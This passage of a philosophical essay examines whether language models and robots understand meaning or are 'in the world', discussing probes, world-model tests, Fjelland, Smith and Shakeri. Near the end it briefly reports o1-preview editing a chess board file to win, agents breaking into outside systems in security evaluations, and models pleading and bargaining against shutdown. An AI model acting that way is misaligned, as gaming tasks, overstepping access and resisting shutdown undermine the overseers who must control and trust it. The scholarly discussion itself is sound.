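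Bender and Koller's octopus could perhaps learn something similar about the islands, since people mention nearby places together more often than distant ones. What it learned would be more than a list of phrases, but it wouldn't obviously be a map *of the islands* yet. The link to actual latitudes came from the probe's labels, which the model didn't have.

Llama-2 and Othello-GPT are now mainly of historical interest, but later methods also work on some commercial chatbots. Keller and Eisenmann describe research at Anthropic in which researchers split a model's activity into *features*, patterns across many units that each seem to correspond to one concept, and trace how these affect one another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which led to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced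 the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

When the same model wrote rhyming poems, features for possible rhyming words became active before it began the line that would end with one of them. This is surprising in a system that produces one token at a time, and it casts doubt on the idea that such a model can have nothing like an intention beyond the next token. However, people have to examine and name the features by hand, and the method works only for some kinds of prompt.

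### Directions without a street map

Predicting legal moves can be weaker evidence of a world model than it sounds. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, imagine a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, although it keeps no record of the game.

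They therefore looked for harder tests. They trained language models on directions for journeys across Manhattan, each with a start, a destination and a series of moves such as north or east. One model was trained only on shortest routes. For new pairs of places, 97 per cent of its routes were the shortest possible, and a linear probe could identify the current junction 91 per cent of the time.

Two drivers at the same junction with the same destination can take the same onward routes, however they got there. The model often failed to treat such cases alike, scoring 0.10 out of 1 on this measure. Vafa and colleagues also simulated detours by replacing some of the model's moves with random legal ones. The share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent when each move had a 1 per cent chance of being replaced, and to 8 per cent when the chance was 10 per cent.

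So the probe could usually find the junction in a model that got lost after a few unexpected turns. Another model, trained on random walks through the city that reached each junction in far more ways, still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time when each move had an even chance of being replaced. Yet when Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by its routes, the map had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. Random mistakes don't explain this, because correct routes with errors added at the same rate gave a much better map.

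Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello. A model trained on random games passed their tests, while one trained on championship games failed them and broke down as soon as they forced unexpected moves on it. Li and colleagues' best results also came from a model trained on random games, so those results don't show that models usually learn the board this well. Ordinary language models had similar trouble with seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle, but it often judged the same further clue differently depending on which of two equivalent sets of clues it had received.

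These experiments test what a model has learned during training, but a chatbot may also be able to use maps and calculators. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against confusing a model's training with the behaviour of the whole system built around it. A chatbot that can look up a route doesn't need to have learned Manhattan's streets during training, just as a person with a street map doesn't need to have memorised them.

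### Predicting planets without gravity

Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, and could predict their positions without knowing what kept them in orbit. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on mass and distance. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) asked whether a model that had learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's force law.

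They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, after which its predictions for new solar systems were nearly perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it further on examples of the force on a planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Newton's law is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems the best fit was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve distance at all. Other samples gave different formulas, equally nonsensical. A simple method that started from the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law every time.

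They also ran a small test on o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all among the leading models in mid-2025. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict it at the other 440. Most of their answers were poor, although their training text must have included Newton's law many times. The prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, so the models also had to infer that. Newer models have since replaced all three and may well do better.

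Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the orbit model's failure to the way its coordinates were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, so the model began training with no information about which intervals were close together. It learned this only partly, and without accurate distances a model can't work out a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. Their model then learned to fit ellipses. They report that when they also limited it to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of Newton's forces.

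This shows that the failure isn't built into this kind of network. But Liu and colleagues knew which law they hoped to find when they changed the design, so their success is weaker evidence about whether a model would discover an unknown law unaided. It is also unclear why a model should need Newton's forces to represent planets, since Kepler didn't have them and his ellipses were still about planets.

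In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues took models trained on Othello moves and trained them further to reconstruct the board. When a model got some squares wrong, the incorrect board often still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The original training had rewarded only legal moves, so differences between boards that didn't change those moves had no effect on the reward. Yet training on moves also helped with other questions, such as which player had more discs. A model with that training correctly identified the player 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one without it.

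### Defining a rhyme and missing it

In 2025, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven language models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and then to use them. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no.

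The models' definitions were right about 94 per cent of the time. After giving a correct definition, the models averaged 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for producing them, on a scale where 0 means no mistakes and 1 means chance performance. Mancoridis and colleagues called this gap between defining a concept and applying it *Potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages that Prince Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

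Their argument about tests is likely to stay relevant longer than the scores, which came from models that companies have since replaced. Someone who can define an ABAB rhyme can nearly always recognise one, so a teacher learns a lot by asking for the definition. If a model can define the rhyme without being able to recognise it, we learn much less by asking it the same question. But a model that misses a rhyme doesn't necessarily lack the concept. Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for rhyming words that did more than support a memorised definition, since they helped to determine how its lines ended.

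A related experiment suggests one reason for such gaps. Keller and Eisenmann describe a story in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly answered that she would expect chocolate, but often gave the same answer when the bag was transparent. Other researchers found that telling the models that people can see what is inside a transparent bag removed many of these errors. Given this fact, the models could often work out what she would believe.

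### More squiggles?

If the man in the Chinese room carried out Othello-GPT's calculations by hand, a researcher could read the position of every disc from his papers. If she changed a few numbers while he was away, he would hand out different moves, still without knowing that he was playing a game.

Searle could classify anything a researcher finds inside a running program as more syntax, so no probe or intervention could refute his premise that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics. But the experiments do weaken the impression that nothing in the Chinese room corresponds to what the symbols are about, which is part of what makes his conclusion seem obvious.

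These findings matter more to theories of what would make a state meaningful. On conceptual role theories, a state gets its meaning from its connections to other states, and researchers at Anthropic traced some of the connections that lead from Dallas to Austin inside a language model. Potemkin understanding is a real problem on these theories, because someone who can't use a concept lacks many of the connections that give it its meaning.

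Teleosemantic theories explain what a state represents by what it is *for*. The altered Othello-GPT appears to make an error, since it predicts moves that would be legal on the altered board but are illegal in the actual game. To call this a misrepresentation, we also need to know that training kept the state *because* it tracked the discs. That is plausible, since tracking them improves the model's predictions, but probing the finished model can't establish it. A researcher would have to follow the state through training, and might find that its function was narrower than expected, as with the models whose incorrect boards still gave the right legal moves.

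There were no physical discs either, because a computer generated the 20 million games as lists of moves. The researchers supplied the board when they labelled the data for their probes. A different game with the same structure would fit the model's states equally well. Fodor raised this difficulty about a computer that could be playing chess or simulating a war. The difficulty is less serious for Llama-2, because people wrote its training text about actual places, and much of what they wrote depended on where those places are.

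If we assume that the taxi model knows its way around Manhattan, we will predict its behaviour correctly until the first few detours and then usually get it wrong. On Dennett's view, there is no further fact about whether it really knew the streets.

These findings change very little for other theories. Mandelkern and Linzen trace the reference of "Peano" to the history of the name, so a model's use of the name could refer to him even if no probe found anything about him in the model. Harnad would point out that a map learned from text still isn't connected to any senses. And if Horgan is right that aboutness requires experience, a complete account of the model's features would still leave out what would make them about anything.

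These findings also don't answer Haugeland's objection. Keller and Eisenmann report that a linear classifier, after some preliminary processing, could use the activity of one layer in a small Llama model to distinguish true statements from false ones with 94 per cent accuracy. They conclude that a model can give a false answer even though an earlier layer has separated truth from falsehood. A person who did that would be lying or careless, but Haugeland would ask whether anything in the model is committed to getting the answer right.

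## Whether neural networks, agents and robots are in the world, 2019–2026

Researchers can read the position of an Othello disc from a network's activity without learning whether anything matters to the network. For philosophers who follow Heidegger, that is the more important question. Ragnar Fjelland, a philosopher of science at the University of Bergen, revived Dreyfus's case after neural networks had begun to do things that Dreyfus thought no digital computer could do. Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, agrees that computers have become very good at particular tasks. He denies that they can ever have artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which would match the breadth of human intelligence. His argument runs roughly as follows:

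1. Humanlike intelligence requires a grasp of causes and an understanding of other people.
2. A being can acquire these only by acting in the world, growing up in it and belonging to a culture.
3. Computers do none of these things.
4. Therefore computers can't acquire humanlike intelligence.

### Good shape

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Expert players often can't explain their choices and may say only that a position has "good shape". AlphaGo trained on 150,000 games between competent players and then played against earlier versions of itself, so nobody had to put good shape into words. Fjelland therefore accepts that computers can handle tacit knowledge, though Dreyfus had expected them to fail at it.

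But Fjelland thinks AlphaGo's tacit knowledge works only in an idealised world. Husserl had accused Galileo of replacing the world people live in with one of mathematical objects, and Fjelland thinks AlphaGo's skill belongs to the mathematical world. A Go board has 361 points, the rules stay the same, and nothing off the board affects who wins.

To show what such a world leaves out, he retells a story by the American author Theodore Roszak. A conscientious psychiatrist listens to patients who have nightmares, think about suicide or believe that people are watching them and mean to hurt them. Despite his efforts, they all get worse. Then we learn that his office is in Buchenwald and the patients are prisoners. Someone who knew everything about their brain chemistry, but not where the office was, would misunderstand the whole scene.

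The story is a good argument against explaining people by their brain chemistry alone, but a weaker one against language models, which were still new when Fjelland wrote. Current chatbots readily explain what is wrong with the psychiatrist's approach once the prompt mentions Buchenwald. Unlike records of Go games, ordinary text is full of descriptions of how people live, including survivors' accounts of the camps. Most of what anyone now knows about Buchenwald comes from such writing. Fjelland could reply that reading helps people only because they have been frightened or ill themselves, but he would have to argue for that separately, because his point about AlphaGo doesn't establish it.

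### Whose hand is it?

Fjelland's evidence about conversation came from Mitsuku, a chatbot that by 2019 had won five Loebner Prizes, awarded in an annual contest based on Turing's test. He asked whose hand he would be holding if he shook Mitsuku's. The chatbot answered correctly and called the question dumb. When he asked why it was dumb, its answer strayed from the question, and when he tried again it replied "Why do I exist?" Fjelland wrote that any child could have explained why the question was dumb, and he concluded that computers fail because they are not in the world.

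Mitsuku was a poor choice for testing this. Its developer, Steve Worswick, had written its replies largely by hand, as responses to patterns in what the user typed. It was therefore the kind of program Dreyfus had already criticised, and its failures were not evidence about neural networks.

Fjelland also claimed that computers can't pass the full Turing test, for the same reason. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen describe an experiment in which each judge typed to a person and a program side by side for five minutes and then decided which was the person. Judges judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the person 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. They chose it 36 per cent of the time without those instructions, and chose ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, 23 per cent of the time.

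Five minutes of small talk isn't very demanding, and a longer test with expert judges would be harder. The fall from 73 to 36 per cent also suggests that much of GPT-4.5's success depended on playing a part. Still, this was a more serious test than asking about a handshake. Either GPT-4.5 was in the world, or passing for human in this way doesn't require being in the world. Fjelland would surely choose the second, but then he needs other evidence that general intelligence does require it.

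### Pushing the needle

His argument about causes is more specific. A falling barometer is a sign that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down won't bring one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, on whom Fjelland relies, would write this as

$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{needle low}) > P(\text{storm}), \qquad P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{needle low})) = P(\text{storm}),$$

where *do* means that somebody has set the needle. In *The Book of Why* (2018), Pearl and Dana Mackenzie proposed a "mini-Turing test" limited to causal questions. They thought that neural networks would fail it because these systems learn only which things go together. Pearl and Mackenzie blamed the lack of a model of reality, whereas Fjelland blames the lack of a body. To find out whether one thing causes another, he argues, someone has to change the first and see what happens to the second, and computers can't intervene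 in the world.

Fjelland's main example is John Snow's work on cholera in London in the 1850s, but it supports him less than he thinks. Customers of a company that drew its water from a polluted part of the Thames suffered 315 deaths per 10,000 households, compared with 37 for a rival company. Snow hadn't assigned anyone to either company. The comparison was persuasive because the two companies' pipes ran down many of the same streets, so their customers were otherwise much alike. Fjelland also mentions that the epidemic ended after Snow closed a pump, but Snow admitted that it was already dying down.

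So people can discover causes by careful observation. They can also read about interventions that others have made, as nearly everyone who knows that smoking causes cancer has done. Computers do intervene. An AI agent repairing a program can remove one line, run the program again and check whether the fault is gone. This is John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", which Fjelland presents as the way to identify a cause.

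A network can learn to experiment without running any experiments during training. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks to imitate recordings of an expert who first tested which variables affected which and then used the results to reach a goal. Afterwards the networks ran experiments of their own and used causal links that had never occurred in the recordings.

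Tests that put causal questions in words have given mixed results. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 was right 97 per cent of the time about which of two familiar quantities, such as altitude and temperature, causes the other. But its training text contains the answers to many such questions, and Matej Zečević and colleagues called models like it "causal parrots". Zhijing Jin and colleagues used letters instead of familiar quantities, so that models could not rely on those answers. For example, if A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, and there are no hidden causes, then A must cause C, since otherwise A and B would be correlated too. GPT-4 and sixteen other models did little better than chance on such problems. By 2025, according to Kacper Kadziolka and Saber Salehkaleybar, models that write out intermediate steps were doing much better on the same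 test.

Fjelland also pointed to DeepMind's financial losses and doubted that what worked for Go would work for harder scientific problems. Later in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory experiments, although it used a different method from AlphaGo's.

None of this refutes Fjelland's thesis, because someone can still hold that computers have no everyday world and that general intelligence, in the full sense, requires one. But he attributed the failures to computers not being in the world, and although computers still have no childhood, many of those failures have since disappeared.

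### Reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, argued in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* that even the most powerful calculation is of a different order from human intelligence, according to the University of Toronto, where he taught. He calls what computers do *reckoning*. In the abstract of a talk, *Reckoning and Judgment*, Smith predicts that reckoning systems will change the world and says that both symbolic programs and neural networks excel at reckoning. He says they lack *judgment*, which he defines as dispassionate thought that is grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action and suits the situation.

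The difference might show up in a bank, where a program approves a loan because the applicant's income has tripled. A good loan officer asks where the money came from and learns that it was an insurance payment after a fire. She asks because she cares whether the figure reflects the applicant's life.

A programmer could add a rule about insurance payments, but Smith doesn't think that more rules or more computing power would help. Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* explains that he thinks the barrier is how algorithms engage with the world. *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* quotes him as saying that neither deep learning nor any successor proposed so far will achieve genuine intelligence. It adds that "dispassionate" in his definition means fair and open-minded and doesn't exclude caring, which brings him close to Haugeland's complaint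 that computers don't give a damn.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023) objects that Smith's idea of judgment is highly idealised. His idea may be a proper standard for intelligence, but it gives less guidance than he suggests about when to use AI. Many loan officers just follow the form, and a program that checks for insurance payments might treat applicants better than they do. Smith can answer that even a careless loan officer is capable of judgment, but he then has to say what that capability is. Including commitment in the definition doesn't explain why a machine couldn't have it.

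Unpopular Front's *Reason v. Rule* tries to explain this with Aristotle's distinction between technique and practical wisdom. Aristotle thought young people can be brilliant at geometry but can't have practical wisdom, because it takes long experience of particular cases. On this view, AI may have technique, but it can only behave and not really *act*. Aristotle's reason doesn't obviously support that conclusion. If young people lack experience of particular cases, an agent that worked for years and learned from its mistakes might get some.

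### Chaos and conversation

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith (not Brian Cantwell Smith, who made the reckoning argument) offer a mathematical argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025). They hold that a machine with general intelligence would have to emulate the human brain and nervous system, and that engineers would need a mathematical model that predicts how such a system behaves. But the brain is a *complex system*. Its parts affect one another in ways that depend on context, energy constantly flows through it, and tiny differences in its state can have large effects later. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can build an adequate model of such a system.

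A simple formula shows the difficulty with tiny differences. Start with a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly apply

$$x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1 - x_t).$$

A small error in the starting number roughly doubles at each step. After 40 steps, an error of $10^{-12}$ grows to about $10^{-12} \times 2^{40} \approx 1$. That is as large as the whole range, so the prediction is useless.

But a program that starts from the slightly wrong number still produces a good sequence of the same kind. A weather model can't predict whether it will rain in Bergen on a particular day next year, yet it can generate realistic Norwegian weather. Similarly, an artificial speaker only has to say something a sensible person might say, not predict what a particular woman will say next. So the second step of the argument, from emulating the brain to predicting it, is too demanding. The first step is also doubtful, since a machine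 might be intelligent without emulating a brain.

Landgrebe and Smith's second argument is about machine learning. A network learns from examples, which help only if future cases resemble them. Language keeps changing, and each conversation develops differently, so they think no set of examples can be representative. In *There is no general AI* (2019) they argued that general intelligence requires mastering human dialogue, and that machines can't do this, for mathematical reasons.

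Language models have made this much less plausible. If a user invents a word and explains it, a current chatbot can normally use it correctly immediately, although the word was not in its training data. Landgrebe and Smith could say that mastering dialogue "in its full generality" includes much more, such as keeping up a friendship through ten years of changing circumstances. No chatbot has done that, but the mathematics of chaos doesn't prove it impossible.

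### Relevance by multiplication

Heman Shakeri, a data scientist, accepts most of the machine successes that counted against Dreyfus. In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Shakeri (2026) asks what a machine is doing when it succeeds, and looks for the answer in the attention mechanism of language models.

Take the sentence "He sent back the hamburger because it was burned." When a model processes "it", it compares a vector for "it", $\mathbf{q}$, with a vector $\mathbf{k}_j$ for each earlier token. Leaving out a scaling factor, the scores and the resulting weights are

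$$s_j = \mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{k}_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}.$$

If "hamburger" scores 3 and "he" scores 1, and we ignore the other words, "hamburger" gets a weight of about 0.88 and "he" gets 0.12. The model then adds mostly hamburger information to its vector for "it". This is a way to find what is relevant without anyone writing a rule for burned food or listing every case beforehand, which Dreyfus thought no program could do.

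Shakeri replies that the model computes relevance but doesn't *care* about it. He distinguishes uncertainty from ambiguity. A model can give one reading of a situation 60 per cent and another 40 per cent, but he thinks it can't recognise that some situations call for a commitment rather than a probability. His example is a hospital program that cuts costs by refusing care to expensive patients. He accepts the explanation engineers would give, that somebody gave the program the wrong objective, but thinks it is incomplete because the program can't consider whether it should be optimising at all. A manager who imposes a cruel work schedule may at least feel that something is wrong.

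The hospital program had information only about costs, so it predictably didn't object. A chatbot that reviews the same plan will usually point out that it harms patients. Shakeri would say that the chatbot only produces the polite average of what its human raters prefer. That may be true, but it replaces the claim that computers can't raise the objection with a claim about what produces it. He also says that his interpretation, based on Heidegger, doesn't replace the ordinary statistical explanations. This makes it hard to refute, but also hard to use to predict what the next model will fail to do.

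### Sunscreen for heavy rain

In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025), Richard Ackermann and Simeon Emanuilov use similar ideas to try to explain why models produce fluent falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. They argue that tokens in a language model relate only to other tokens. Words about Aristotle, Galileo and the heavens often occur together, so a model may accept a prompt's suggestion that Aristotle learned from Galileo, who was born nearly two thousand years later. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that people don't make this mistake because people live in time. They predict that hallucinations will cluster where human understanding depends on time, mood, upbringing or the use of things.

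Ackermann and Emanuilov take their examples from GPT-4. In one, a man who has forgotten his umbrella reaches for sunscreen, "knowing the forecast called for heavy rain". In another, a boy in East Berlin during the Cold War learns early that capitalism is the best path. Given a prompt in which a flashlight is in a drawer and its batteries are on a shelf, the model's output places the flashlight on the shelf. Ackermann and Emanuilov show one output for each of seven prompts and don't report how often GPT-4 completed the same prompts sensibly. They concede that newer models are less likely to confuse Aristotle's dates.

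They also claim that this kind of model has no option to decline, since it must always produce another token. But "I don't know" is a series of tokens too, and developers can reward it. Adam Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), blame the way people mark the answers. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, it always pays to guess. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, then a guess with probability $p$ of being right pays only when

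$$p - c(1 - p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{1 + c}.$$

If a wrong answer loses three points, for example, a model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. This explanation doesn't use the idea of a world, and it implies that better marking would reduce hallucination.

Ackermann and Emanuilov say that retrieval tools and further training only mask the problem. If every improvement counts as masking, no result can count against their claim. But their idea that errors cluster around time, mood and tools is testable. Researchers could compare questions on these subjects with questions on other subjects that come up equally often in the training text, and see whether the first group still produces more errors.

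### Games without instructions

AlphaGo's designers specified which game it was playing. Dreyfus complained that Pengi's programmers had decided beforehand what could matter. ARC-AGI-3, a test published by the ARC Prize Foundation in 2026, removes that help. It consists of small on-screen games with no instructions, so the player has to find out by acting what the controls do, what the goal is and which of the coloured shapes matter. Humans can solve all of the games.

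A system without a world should find the games in the foundation's test difficult. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent using the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The early scores fitted that expectation, and anyone who cited them in support of Fjelland should count the September score against him.

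On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same games with a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model sees from earlier in a game. Much of the remaining difficulty therefore seems to have been retaining the right information from earlier play, which is the relevance problem again. Engineers made this easier by designing better ways to manage the record, though a person who writes notes on a pad also relies on a tool that someone else designed.

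A follower of Dreyfus can fairly say that these games are still micro-worlds, because everything that matters to the next move is on the screen. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. But the games fit Fjelland's description of an idealised world slightly less well than Go did, because part of the task is to work out what kind of world the game is.

### Other people's kitchens

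Fjelland thought computers weren't in the world because they had no bodies. Some newer robots run on a *vision-language-action model*, a network that takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the dishes in the sink" and produces movements of the arms and wheels. Engineers usually start with a model already trained on text and pictures from the internet, then train it further on recordings of people operating robots.

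The company Physical Intelligence reported in April 2025 that robots running its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data. The robots made plenty of mistakes, but they dealt with unfamiliar cupboards, plates and dirty laundry, whereas Brooks's Herbert could collect only drinks cans.

A successor the company announced in November 2025 also learned from its own attempts at folding laundry, building boxes and making espresso. Part of the system continually estimates how many steps remain before the task succeeds. If the estimate goes up after a movement, the movement probably made matters worse, and training makes that movement less likely. At least in training, this is something like the sense of doing better or worse that Dreyfus found missing in Pengi.

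These robots have bodies, act on real objects and learn from the results. If being in the world is mainly skilled coping, they are at least beginning to qualify. But Heidegger also held that tools belong to a chain of purposes. A cup is for holding coffee, and the coffee is for someone to drink. A robot that handles the cup has no use of its own for it, so the chain still ends with a person.

*Being-in-the-World-Model* argues from Heidegger that robots and physics simulations are the wrong place to look for machine understanding. Many researchers expect systems that learn how objects move to achieve the understanding that language models lack. But Heidegger's "world" is a web of significance, not a collection of moving objects, so on this reading language models may be closer to having a world. This usefully corrects Fjelland's emphasis on bodies. A model trained only on videos of falling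 cups would predict where the pieces land, but a model can learn from text that the cup was a wedding present. Still, a description of what a wedding present means to people doesn't make the present mean anything to the model.

### Could anything be at stake for an agent?

David Weinberger of Harvard argues that things can matter only to a being with a living body. His 2026 essay for the MIT Press Reader, summarised by the Vietnamese site Kiến Thức, draws on both Searle and Heidegger. An empty jar can be a drinking glass or a flowerpot, depending on what someone needs. People have needs because they get hungry, hurt and tired, and they always care about particular things, such as a relative or a pet. A chatbot can generate a moving description of hunger without ever having been hungry. Weinberger concludes that better simulations of thought won't make machines conscious. His point about hunger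 leaves open whether a machine might have needs of another kind.

Computers in 2026 have effects on the world, but this does not show that anything is at stake for them. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that year that agents in security evaluations had broken into the systems of outside organisations. A falling tree also affects its neighbours, and nothing is at stake for the tree. Consequences matter to an agent only if they are consequences for the agent itself.

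In a book published in 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote that whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win is "between you and your dictionary". The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* disagrees, arguing that whether AI systems really want things affects what they will do. It makes almost no difference for Stockfish, which only chooses chess moves, but a person who badly wanted to win might also practise, distract her opponent or cheat.

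In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, gave language models access to a computer and told them to win a game against Stockfish. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes edited the file that recorded where the pieces were to give itself a winning position. This looks more like wanting to win than anything Stockfish does. But Haugeland's chess player would have put the pieces back because she cares whether the game is chess, whereas the model pursued a win without any commitment to the practice that gives winning its point.

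Suppose an agent handles the bookings for a small theatre. It has trained on thousands of similar tasks, keeps notes from one month to the next, and loses some permissions if it double-books the hall. The best case for saying that something is at stake for the agent starts from what happens when something matters to a person. It directs her attention, stays with her from one situation to the next and makes her give up other things. If avoiding double bookings does all this in the agent, then anyone who says that avoiding them still doesn't *really* matter to it should explain what is missing, and pointing out that the agent isn't alive only repeats the conclusion.

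Shakeri answers that such systems have no mortality. In reinforcement learning, designers usually discount a reward $t$ steps away by a factor of $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly less than 1. He says that this discounting keeps the sums finite and doesn't represent death. But the same formula describes a system whose run has a $1 - \gamma$ chance of ending at every step. If $\gamma = 0.99$, the run lasts about 100 steps on average. Since the mathematics can easily represent a finite future, Shakeri needs to rely on his other point, that the system doesn't mind if that future ends.

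He also says that a zebra's brain reduces its errors in the service of a life, whereas an AI system minimises its loss "as its entire being". But minimising loss describes training. Once trained, a model normally no longer minimises anything, and its weights stay the same whatever happens in the world.

That suggests the best case on the other side, which is that the agent seems to have nothing beyond the tasks it is given. If the theatre's owner changes one paragraph of instructions, the same model will do the same work for a rival theatre. If somebody deletes its notes, it starts again without missing them. Thousands of copies may be running at once, and it is hard to say what would suffer a loss if one of them failed. A barrister can also argue for either side, but she has a life outside her work that she can't swap for somebody else's.

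The shutdown experiment by Ackermann and Emanuilov gives this some support. They told twelve language models that the models were about to be shut down, ten times under each of three conditions. When a made-up history of reasoning came first, ten of the twelve produced more pleading, bargaining and protest. When the prompt began with a reminder that the model had no self or goals, most produced less. A frightened person is unlikely to stop being afraid on hearing that there are no selves. The study was small and a program scored the responses, but it suggests that the models' apparent fear depended heavily on the text in front of them.

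The second case is the better one for agents that take their goals from a prompt. But these are facts about how companies currently build agents. It would be much harder to dismiss a single system that kept learning throughout its existence, that nobody could copy or reset, and that kept the same aims whatever its instructions were. Such a system would also be much harder to control, which gives developers a good reason not to build it.

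### What would count against the thesis?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, wrote in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* that statistics amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense". This is a fair challenge to anyone who says that computers aren't in the world but won't say what difference that makes. But Block's lookup table showed that conversation isn't the only possible evidence.

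Fjelland's thesis, as he states it, is that machines without a body, a childhood and a culture will never have humanlike intelligence, so such a machine that plainly had it would refute him. A high score on one more test wouldn't be enough. But suppose an agent ran the theatre for several years, and dealt with a broken boiler during a sold-out week, an actor's illness and a noise campaign by the neighbours about as well as a good manager would. If it did equally well after being moved to a school or a farm, it would be unreasonable to go on saying that general intelligence requires a childhood.

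Brian Cantwell Smith and Shakeri need a test of aims as well as competence. The owner might tell the agent to fill as many seats as possible, and the agent might find that it could do so by booking an act that would humiliate the local people the theatre was meant to serve. To pass, the agent would have to notice this problem without a hint, object even though complying would earn it a higher score, and take the same position however the owner worded the request. Researchers could also check whether the same internal state guided the agent's objections in different situations, or whether each objection had a separate source in the prompt.

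If an agent passed, a defender of the thesis could still say that it had only simulated judgment and that nothing mattered to it. No behaviour could count against this version of the thesis, so its defenders have to argue for it without citing machines' mistakes.

The claim about bodies is easier to test than either of these. Engineers could train two models on the same text, give one of them several years of robot experience as well, and ask both which things are too hot to hold, too heavy to lift alone or likely to frighten a child. If the two did equally well on questions that the text hadn't already answered, that part of common sense would not require bodily experience.
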